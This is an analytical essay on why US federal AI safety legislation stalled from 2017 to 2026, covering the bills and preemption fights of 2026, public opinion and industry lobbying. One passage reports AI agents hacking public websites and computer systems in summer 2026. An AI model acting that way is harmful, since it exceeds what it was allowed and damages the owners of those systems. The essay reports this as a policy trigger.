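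Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July. It came closer than the June draft to putting one official in charge. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license independent organisations to inspect the largest developers. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to stop building, releasing or using it. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The developer could challenge either.

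According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That clause would have prevented agencies from giving a company conflicting orders, but it would also have made the country depend on one department. If the Secretary hesitated, another agency with better information could not act under its own powers.

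The July bill still blocked new state duties on frontier developers, but only for transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports, which the federal law would cover. States could keep their laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defended a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

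Each side had a reasonable point. A developer has one set of training runs and would waste effort writing fifty slightly different reports about them. But only a few states had passed frontier laws, and New York had copied much of California's, so the patchwork was still small. Preempting state laws would also mean relying heavily on Congress to update the federal law, which it had not yet passed in any form.

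The Senate was working on its own bill. Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar discussed requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and letting the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a dispute over who would run the safety tests. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on the subject before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

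Meanwhile, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on a separate bill. In 2025 the two had proposed putting a testing programme in the Energy Department, while Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on the bill and that the committee could not take it up before the November elections.

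After Democrats won both chambers in those elections, preemption largely disappeared from the main safety bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Maloy, a Utah Republican, also wanted to let states add safeguards. A full discussion draft was out by early December.

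By then Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three bills would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models, and that none would preempt stronger state laws. The table shows where each federal effort stood on 5 December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Effect on state laws | Status |
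|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nobody | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Existing departments | Lawsuits and funding threats | Issued, but cannot preempt by itself |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | CAISI, with many other agencies | Three-year preemption of laws on development | Replaced by narrower bill |
| Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Disputed | Preemption | Stalled in September |
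| FRONTIER Act | New Commerce official | July version blocked state frontier rules; revised version allows stronger laws | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | New Commerce regulator | Allows stronger laws | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator, which must approve models before release | Allows stronger laws | Introduced |

Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to start again.

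### The dispute over a select committee

In 2017 John Hickenlooper, then governor of Colorado, asked Musk what leaders should do about AI. On 19 November 2026 Hickenlooper, now a senator, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for Senate majority leader, that the Senate was acting too slowly. He suggested a select committee on AI that would "complement" the existing committees and help senators keep up with the technology (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). Two months earlier, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026).

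Van Hollen instead proposed a joint committee with members from both chambers and wanted to strengthen the existing committees' oversight of AI companies, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. He said Congress should pass some enforceable safeguards immediately while developing a longer-term system.

Either committee would be of limited help unless it could write bills. Many select committees can hold hearings but must leave legislation to others. Hickenlooper did not say whether his would have the power to write bills. Without it, Cruz's successor as Commerce chair would have as much control over AI bills as before. But the chairs who would lose authority to a committee with that power have good reason to oppose it. Congress did once give a joint committee control of nuclear energy legislation, from 1946 to 1977, but critics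 came to see the committee as too close to the industry it oversaw.

Schumer had already tried working outside the committees in 2023, when, as majority leader, he organised off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. The meetings led to a policy "roadmap" in May 2024, which left most of the legislation to the ordinary committees. They let senators learn about AI together but did not settle who would write the law. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the closed-door approach a consequential mistake and want the next leader to do the work in public. The leadership contest was still open at the end of November.

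### Did clear authority lead to rules?

If divided authority held back regulation before 2021, agencies with a clear mandate should have done more than the others, and the FAA did. It required owners to register small drones in 2015 and issued its main rules for commercial drones in 2016. In 2017 a federal court struck down registration for hobbyists because Congress had barred the FAA from making rules for model aircraft. The ruling stopped the agency immediately, but Congress restored the requirement about seven months later, which shows that it could return authority fairly quickly when it wanted to. The drone rules are only partial evidence about AI because they apply whether or not a drone uses it.

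The FDA also made binding decisions, because companies needed its permission to sell many medical products. NHTSA had an equally clear mandate over cars, but in 2016 it and its parent department issued only voluntary guidance on automated driving, which they revised three times by January 2020. The FTC mostly gave advice, although in 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms it had built with data obtained deceptively from Facebook users.

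The kind of authority an agency had seems to have mattered as much as how clear that authority was. A new medical device that needs FDA approval stays off the market until the agency grants it, so the manufacturer wants a decision. A carmaker can usually sell a new feature without any action from NHTSA, provided the car meets existing standards. An agency with optional powers has to choose to start a long and contested process.

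In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed that some automated traders register and keep their source code available for inspection. Trading firms objected strongly. The commission withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and adopted broader principles for exchanges that December. The commission clearly had authority over futures markets, and the proposal covered a narrow subject, so neither the difficulty of defining AI nor the lack of a regulator can explain the withdrawal.

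### Cause or effect?

Congress can put one agency in charge of a subject when it considers the subject important enough. It created the Department of Homeland Security from 22 agencies about 14 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2010, after the financial crisis, it moved consumer financial protection from seven agencies to one new bureau. So authority over AI was divided in 2017 at least partly because Congress gave the subject low priority. A sentence in a bill could have put the Commerce Department in charge, as the bills of 2026 would.

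Congress is much less willing to reorganise itself. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks complained in 2004 that 88 committees and subcommittees still oversaw parts of the new Department of Homeland Security. Hickenlooper's proposal therefore looks harder to achieve than a new agency, though it would cost far less.

Congress still had no frontier AI law a month after the 2026 midterms, even though more than half of voters had called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. Its members had argued over the previous year about who should test models and whether states could keep their own rules. These arguments took time that a single established regulator and committee might have saved.

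State legislatures had fewer of these disputes but were still cautious. They had the authority to pass strict bills on frontier AI, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest failed and milder ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

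## Low public attention and no triggering event

Musk did not expect people to act on his warning. He told the governors in 2017 that people don't know how to react "until people see, like, robots going down the street killing people." According to e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he then said that normally many bad things happen, the public protests, and after many years the government sets up a regulatory agency, while companies resist.

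Musk gave a longer version on Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018. In his account, a new technology causes damage or death, which leads to an outcry and then an investigation. Years later a committee is formed, followed by rulemaking and eventually regulations. Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI* reports his example of seat belts, which he said took ten years to become compulsory even though the deaths were obvious. He thought ten years would be too late for AI.

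The press mostly ignored the argument. Most of the coverage was about Musk smoking marijuana towards the end of the two-and-a-half-hour interview, as Indie Auto's *Elon Musk’s infamous interview* complains.

### Kingdon's three conditions

In Musk's account, regulation seems slow but inevitable once enough people have been hurt. The political scientist John Kingdon described a less automatic process in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on health and transport in or around the US government.

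Kingdon thought a new law usually needs three things at the same moment. People in government have to see a condition as a problem they should fix, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. Somebody must already have worked out a solution, and the political mood, the party in power and the main interest groups must favour action. He called such a moment a policy window, and thought it could close within months if attention moved elsewhere or a key official left.

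When Elon Musk called for AI regulation in July 2017, no AI disaster had occurred and nobody had drafted the rule he wanted. Political conditions were also unfavorable, since President Trump had ordered agencies that January to identify two old regulations to repeal for every new one. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in 2019, proposed a solution to a different problem, biased software, but the political conditions had hardly changed.

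Kingdon's theory is easy to apply after the fact, because anyone explaining a failure can usually find a missing condition. It is more useful for comparing cases, since it implies that a surge of attention will produce little law if no proposal is ready or the people in power oppose legislation.

### Agreeing with a rule and voting on it

In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov, and they published the results in January 2019. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 82% agreed that AI, robots or both needed careful management, and 6% disagreed.

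The same people did not think AI was an urgent danger. Each respondent rated five of 15 global risks, such as extreme weather and cyberattacks, for how likely they were in the next ten years and how much harm they would do. AI was among the risks rated both less likely and less harmful. Yet the median respondent saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person, and 12% of respondents expected the result to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have expected the worst harm to come after the ten years the question covered.

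People who agreed that AI needs "careful management" didn't necessarily want a law. In a survey by the Center for the Governance of AI, respondents trusted most technology companies slightly more than federal or state governments to develop and manage AI. Many also didn't notice AI in their own lives, and most of those asked didn't think that Google Search or Netflix's recommendations used it.

A legislator cares about how many people would change their vote over an issue. Suppose 80,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want AI rules, but only 1% of them, or 800, would switch candidates over it. If the other 20,000 fear for local technology jobs and 10% of them, or 2,000, would switch, a legislator who supported the popular position would lose a net 1,200 votes.

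For example, a Senate proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers failed in April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Polls put support for wider checks at around 90%, but the proposal got 54 votes and needed 60.

AI had not become an election issue. In January 2019, the Pew Research Center asked Americans how important 18 policy priorities were, and AI was not among them. Its absence suggests that pollsters saw little reason to ask about it, though it doesn't show how voters would have ranked it.

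### AI in Congress before 2021

Congress's interest in AI was growing quickly, but from almost nothing. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* counts 17 mentions of AI in congressional records in 2015–16, 149 in 2017–18 and 506 in 2019–20. These include mentions in bills, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports, but not floor speeches. Even if each of the 506 mentions had been in a separate bill, AI would have appeared in under 4% of the roughly 14,000 bills and joint resolutions of that Congress.

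Members of Congress proposed one AI bill in 2015 and 130 in 2021. Three of the 2021 bills, about 2%, became law. State legislators proposed 131 AI bills in 2021, a small number for fifty legislatures, but 26 of them, or 20%, passed. If scarce attention had been the main obstacle, the states should have done worse.

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, compared about five million tweets about AI from the public with tweets by members of Congress between 2017 and 2020 to see which concerns about AI reached Congress. He sorted the tweets by whether they treated AI as an economic, geopolitical or ethical issue. Members tended to tweet more about AI after the public did, but when he analyzed the three issues separately, only public discussion of the economic side had this effect, and public discussion of ethics did not seem to influence members.

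Twitter users are not typical voters, and one set of tweets can come before another without causing it. Still, Schiff's result fits what Congress did. The National AI Initiative Act funded research to keep the country competitive, while the bill on biased algorithms died in committee.

### Warnings without victims

Musk asked politicians to act on a harm that had not happened to anyone, so nobody could testify about it and no statistic showed it getting worse. His warning was also easy to dismiss. Six days after the governors' meeting, *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?* (Hagemann, 2017) described his examples as hypothetical doomsaying. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called Musk's fear a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons, according to Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*.

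A politician who prevents a disaster also gets little credit, because voters never see the disaster. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on natural disaster relief but not on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters can at least remember earlier floods, but they had no earlier AI catastrophe to compare with the one Musk warned about.

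Members of Congress who worked on AI mostly focused on harms that people could already see. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* lists algorithmic bias, effects on workers, facial recognition and deepfakes among the subjects of bills in 2019–20.

### Scandals about data and elections

Technology companies were getting plenty of attention from Congress in these years, but for reasons other than AI. In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a data breach that affected about 147 million people. That autumn, lawyers for Facebook, Google and Twitter testified about Russian interference in the 2016 election. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and the following month Mark Zuckerberg answered questions in Congress for about ten hours over two days.

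*The Washington Post* counted more than 30 references to AI in Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony, but he mainly presented it as a way for Facebook to find hate speech and terrorist propaganda. Legislators who were worried about technology therefore heard the industry's most prominent witness describe AI as part of the solution.

The public's concerns were similar. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* asked about 13 problems that AI might cause, and people considered surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy the most pressing. All four involved issues already in the news.

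These scandals had millions of victims and received a great deal of publicity. Yet by the end of 2020 Congress had passed neither a general privacy law nor the Honest Ads Act, a 2017 bill that would have made large platforms disclose who bought political advertisements. Democrats and Republicans disagreed over whether a federal privacy law should override state laws and whether people could sue under it. The Federal Trade Commission did fine Facebook $5 billion in 2019, using powers it already had. Because public outrage over these scandals did not lead to a privacy law, more attention to AI would probably not have been enough to produce AI legislation either.

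### ChatGPT and the hearings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months millions of people had used an AI system that could write essays and code. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38% in December 2022. The 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index counted 181 federal AI bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before.

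On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, who opened the hearing with a recording of AI software imitating his voice. Altman proposed safety standards, independent audits, and an agency that would license AI development above a certain capability level and could revoke licences. This proposal was much closer to a usable bill than his 2015 post. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed about the new agency and repeated IBM's argument for regulating particular uses of AI. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate for regulation.

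More hearings followed, and in September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing law. That autumn Chuck Schumer held nine closed-door meetings called the AI Insight Forums. The first, on 13 September, included Musk, Altman, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Gates, as well as union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. Musk said afterwards that there was "overwhelming consensus".

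The guests agreed only that some regulation should exist, and had not settled on an agency, a licence or a penalty. Many senators also thought Congress should not move too fast. Congress passed no statute putting safety duties on AI developers. The main binding result was the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked.

ChatGPT had drawn public attention to AI without causing a disaster. Legislators could see that AI was powerful, but the worst dangers the witnesses described were still in the future, as they had been in 2017.

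### Harms with a name and a face

Two much narrower problems did lead to binding federal rules. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls from an AI copy of Biden's voice telling them not to vote. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with artificial voices covered voices made by AI. The commission could act so quickly because it already had the authority and had opened an inquiry into AI calls in November 2023.

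The other case took longer because it needed a statute. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and other girls and posted them on Snapchat. Her family struggled for months to get the pictures removed. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and Berry campaigned for it. The House passed it 409–2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

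The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It belongs in the top row of the scale because it imposes a duty on private companies. All three of Kingdon's conditions were present. Legislators could meet a victim, state laws already provided models for the ban, and both parties and the First Lady supported it. Meta and Snap also supported it, so its passage is also consistent with the industry influence explanation.

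A sympathetic victim doesn't guarantee a law. In September 2025, parents told a Senate subcommittee about teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley responded with the GUARD Act, which would restrict AI companions for children. A year later it was still a proposal, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Congress also did not pass a law on driverless cars after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

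### The pressure of 2026

PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reports that by June 2026, voters worried about AI's effects on their communities were pressuring members of Congress. That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into public websites and computer systems, which was close to the triggering event Musk had described. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence.

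Colvin (2026) reports in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more government oversight. According to Solender, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

Public opinion had also shifted. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

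The 91% isn't very different from the 82% who wanted careful management in 2018, although the questions were worded differently. The larger change was in how much the subject mattered to people. In 2018 AI ranked low among global risks, but in the 2026 exit polls more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills near a data centre, which a law on dangerous models would not reduce.

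The politicians who could pass or block a law were divided. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the AI companies should slow down if they wanted to, and did not need the government to tell them to. His Democratic counterpart, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted immediate action. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said he was the only guardrail AI needed. With the president opposed, a bill would probably have needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

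The election also gave Democrats a reason to wait. Most members of Congress were away from Washington from mid-September until after the vote, and NPR reported that Democrats seemed content to hold off because they expected to control at least one chamber from January. A party that expects more power soon may get a stronger law by waiting, even if it considers the problem urgent.

Governors had fewer obstacles. On 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies and "kill switches" that let developers shut down their systems. He could act within days because the legislature had already passed the law.

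### Necessary, sufficient or slow?

The table compares the main surges of attention with the binding federal rules that followed by 5 December 2026.

| What drew attention | Visible victims | Binding federal result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's warnings, 2017–18 | None | None |
| Privacy and election scandals, 2017–18 | Millions of users and voters | A fine under existing law, but no general privacy law |
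| ChatGPT, 2022–23 | Few | Reporting duties by executive order, revoked in January 2025 |
| Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | Voters in one state | Ruling under a 1991 law, after 18 days |
| Sexual deepfakes, 2023–24 | Girls and women, some of whom campaigned | Take It Down Act, May 2025 |
| Rogue AI agents, 2026 | Hacked websites and systems | No law on frontier developers |

Some binding rules pass without wide public attention. Illinois regulated video interviews without a national scandal, and the Commerce Department restricted exports of image-analysis software that few people had heard of. Both rules were narrow and met little organised resistance. A law that lets officials stop a large company from training a model is harder to pass quietly, because the company will notice even if voters don't. Congress has never passed such a law, so it is unclear whether it could do so without public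 pressure.

Public attention isn't enough to produce a law. After the privacy scandals and again in the hearings of 2023, Congress discussed a subject at length without passing the law that many members said they wanted. Low public attention is a good explanation for why Musk's and Altman's early calls stalled so quickly, but more attention would probably have moved the argument on to agencies, preemption and penalties.

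The surge of 2026 may be too recent to judge. The Take It Down Act became law about 19 months after the incident in Texas, with almost no opposition. If a law on frontier developers took as long after the hacks of summer 2026, it would pass in early 2028.

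## Lobbying, voluntary codes and regulatory capture

Several companies that publicly asked for AI regulation also belonged to trade associations that urged governments to regulate slowly. Critics often call this regulatory capture. Companies did try to influence AI policy before 2021, but the term fits those years rather poorly.

### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself and that the rules mainly serve its interests. He thought established companies would often prefer protection from competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new companies that then share it, while a licence that newcomers can't get lets existing companies keep the profits. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start since 1938. The article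 never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but people now associate the phrase with him.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as they would if they only wanted to protect their roads. So it is hard to tell why a government adopted a rule from who benefits from it.

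Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars diagnose capture too easily. They ask for an account of the public interest that others could challenge, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and evidence that the industry not only intended the shift but also did enough to help cause it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what Olney expected.

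US policy on AI before 2021 does not meet this test for capture. There was no AI regulator for companies to capture. Carpenter and Moss would also count the capture of a legislature, but only if policy shifted, and federal policy on AI hardly changed. The government had left new digital technologies largely to the private sector since the 1990s. Carpenter suggested on the website ProMarket that the public interest could be measured by the statutes Congress has passed, among other ways, but Congress had passed no statute on AI safety that officials could have violated.

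Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which companies weaken rules instead of obtaining ones that benefit them. One method is preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, federal bank regulators ruled that some state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. The concept applies much better to the fights over state AI laws in 2025 and 2026 than to 2017, when there were few AI rules to weaken.

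*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Blocking a bill would count, but so would almost any successful lobbying, including a charity's. *Law Proofing the Future* also warns people who want quick action on AI that lawmakers who know little about a technology turn to the dominant companies for expertise.

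### Influence without capture

A company can get what it wants without capturing officials. It can keep an issue off the agenda so that nobody drafts a bill, offer a voluntary code in place of a law, or support regulation in general while opposing the bills that would enact it. Opposing a bill usually leaves a record of letters and testimony, but keeping an issue off the agenda leaves very little evidence.

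*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in early 2024, with AI policy experts who did not then work for a company developing general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Interviewees said companies warned politicians that regulation would hand the lead to China, or moved the discussion to technical details. A former congressional staffer compared debating those details with companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

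Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed what Stigler would have expected, companies using regulation against competitors. One of them doubted that compliance costs would keep anyone out of a business where training a model can cost a billion dollars.

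These are the opinions of a small group, and the interviews took place years after the first industry calls. A later, harsher study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), argues that companies' control over regulation, and over how people talk about AI, threatens the rule of law.

### What the trade associations asked for

On 24 October 2017, three months after Musk spoke to the governors, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) published principles for AI policy. Its members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, according to Inside Privacy. ITI encouraged governments to consider existing policy tools and "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" that might impede AI, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Council representing Apple & other tech companies says AI could add $13T*. It also wanted public money for research and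 protection for source code. At the time, a New York City council member was trying to make city agencies publish source code.

ITI's president, Dean Garfield, explained the timing to Axios by saying that the industry had learned "painful lessons" from staying out of earlier debates about new technology, and that its ability to innovate would depend on how society saw it (MacRumors' *Industry Group Representing Apple and Google Releases AI Policy Principles*). This is fairly good evidence that companies meant to shape the debate, but not that they meant to harm the public. Garfield may well have believed that early rules would be bad.

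The associations kept to this position. In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ITI asked governments to limit mandatory requirements and prefer "self-attestation", in which a company vouches for its own compliance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) worked with more than 50 member companies on ten principles of its own. It wanted governance to be flexible and voluntary, and governments to remove rules that held AI back.

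By the end of 2020, federal policy looked much as ITI had hoped, with research funding, voluntary standards and few new duties. But the Obama White House had reached a similar position in 2016, a year before ITI's principles, so the associations can't have originated it in 2017, though they may have helped to keep it in place.

ITI's principles were also close to what Google and IBM asked for in January 2020. ITI wanted governments to use existing tools and treat each sector separately, Pichai wanted them to build on existing law, and IBM wanted rules for particular uses. A company could therefore ask for "regulation" in a newspaper while its trade association asked for caution, without much contradiction. IBM did go further than ITI by proposing duties to explain decisions and test for bias. Musk's call for a regulator to act before any harm occurred clearly conflicted with ITI's advice.

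Some people who shared Musk's worries still thought a law could wait. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and has funded research on AI risk, told Gizmodo in 2017 that regulation would be needed eventually, but that researchers should first work out what good regulation would look like. He said supporters of regulation were having trouble explaining what to regulate.

### Voluntary codes and "ethics washing"

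Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. It would do research and recommend good practice on subjects such as fairness, safety and privacy. Each founder had a seat on its ten-member board. Fortune (2016) reported that the partnership said it did "not intend to lobby government".

A group that doesn't lobby can still affect policy, because officials who want a ready-made standard may adopt the industry's. But the partnership could not punish anyone. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who studies technology, told Gizmodo that self-regulation can't be enforced when a company breaks ranks, and that AI had too many startups for all of them to sign up. Members could also leave easily, and *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (De Laat, 2021) found that four corporate members, including Salesforce and Deutsche Telekom, appeared to have cancelled their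 membership by early 2021.

Companies also wrote their own principles. De Laat, a Dutch philosopher, identified 24 companies with serious AI expertise that had committed to AI principles, either on their own websites or by joining the partnership. Of the 19 that had published their own, all promised fairness and 18 promised transparency or explainability. The wording was open to interpretation. A bank customer might take "explainability" to mean being told why the bank refused her a loan, while the developer meant a general account of how the software works.

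Critics called this ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused companies of cultivating ethical debates to stall real regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame called Silicon Valley's promotion of ethical AI a "strategic lobbying effort" that used universities to gain respectability. He also thought some large companies might prefer mild regulation to none, because they could more easily afford specialists to deal with it.

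De Laat checked whether 24 companies had kept the promises in their AI principles. He concluded that three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by developing software tools for responsible AI and giving them away, and that it was unfair to accuse them of mere ethics washing. About ten of the 24 had also publicly said that AI needed government regulation, mostly for high-risk uses, so they did not present their principles as a replacement for law.

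Critics accuse companies of adopting voluntary codes to head off legislation. That motive is hard to prove. To prove the effect, critics would need to find legislators who dropped a bill because companies had promised to behave. There is better evidence that codes gave officials an alternative to rules, since the Office of Management and Budget's 2020 memorandum let agencies use voluntary standards instead. The codes were still useful inside companies, where an engineer who objected to a product could quote them to a manager.

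### What lobbying records can show

American companies have to report their federal lobbying every quarter. They list the subjects they lobbied on and their total spending, but not how much they spent on each subject. Google, for example, reported spending about $21 million in 2018 on privacy, competition, tax and many other subjects. The reports for 2014 to 2020 therefore don't show how much companies spent on lobbying about AI.

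A widely quoted later figure has the same problem. Lovely's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* cites an estimate from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, that organisations spent roughly $94 million on AI lobbying in the first quarter of 2023. That total almost certainly includes their spending on other subjects. The number of lobbyists is a little more informative. Wei and colleagues cite research showing that the number working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. Most of this growth came well after the early calls had failed to produce laws.

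### The stalled state bills

The best evidence that companies blocked AI rules in the early years comes from US states. The Markup's *Why It's So Hard to Regulate Algorithms* (2022) reviewed nearly 40 state bills, introduced over about four years, to study or regulate government agencies' use of automated decision systems. These systems help decide, for example, who gets home care and whom to investigate for benefit fraud. Only one bill had passed, and it set up a task force in Vermont whose recommendations the state ignored.

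New York State's 11% success rate is a rough comparison. If 40 unrelated bills each had an 11% chance of passing, the probability that at most one would pass is about 6%. So these bills probably did worse than usual, although some were still pending and several were new versions of bills that had already failed.

California's bill encouraged, but did not require, companies selling such systems to the state to report on their effects. Even so, 26 industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce signed a letter calling this too burdensome. They represented technology companies, banks, insurers and medical device makers. Vinhcent Le, who helped write the bill, said its supporters had wanted to cover private companies too. When they narrowed it to government systems to reduce opposition, industry began to argue that it would cost taxpayers millions.

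Lobbyists also said the definitions were too broad. Le's side had to add a line saying the bill did not cover calculators or spreadsheets. In Washington State, a lobbyist for the Internet Association, which represented large technology companies, suggested that a similar bill would ban red-light cameras. The companies had a point, because definitions are hard to write. But The Markup found that the bills used much the same definitions as Canada's rules and the EU's proposals, and an opponent who only wanted a clearer definition could have offered one.

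Bob Hasegawa, the Washington bill's sponsor, called corporate influence "the big obstacle". He is not a neutral source, but a LexisNexis report also describes staunch business opposition to bills requiring audits of algorithms. Those bills failed in at least four states.

Police and government agencies were also obstacles. A police association in Washington testified that a bill would affect most of the work of the state crime laboratory. Government agencies often refused to tell legislators which systems they used, which made it hard to show that there was a problem. New York City's agencies listed only 16 systems, which members of its task force thought was far too few. Bills that would only have created study groups failed in five states, even though they didn't directly threaten any company's sales.

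Industry opposition does not seem to fully explain why so little law passed. If it did, rules for private companies' algorithms should have been the hardest to pass, but The Markup found that they had done slightly better than rules for government algorithms. Illinois regulated video interviews, Colorado banned discriminatory algorithms in insurance, and New York City required bias audits of hiring software. These laws may have survived because each covered one industry or one use. Some early supporters of the New York City law also thought it had become too weak.

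The argument also continued after a law passed. Colorado enacted a broad law on AI bias in 2024, and legislators then delayed its start until June 2026. By early 2026, a working group set up by the governor had proposed replacing it, according to CAID, which tracks state AI bills.

### Cheap talk and costly support

Neither Musk nor Altman appears to have lobbied much for the regulation he proposed before 2021. OpenAI reported no federal lobbying until 2023. Tesla lobbied states, but for permission to sell cars directly to customers. To capture a regulator, the two men would have needed to help create one, and they made little effort to do so.

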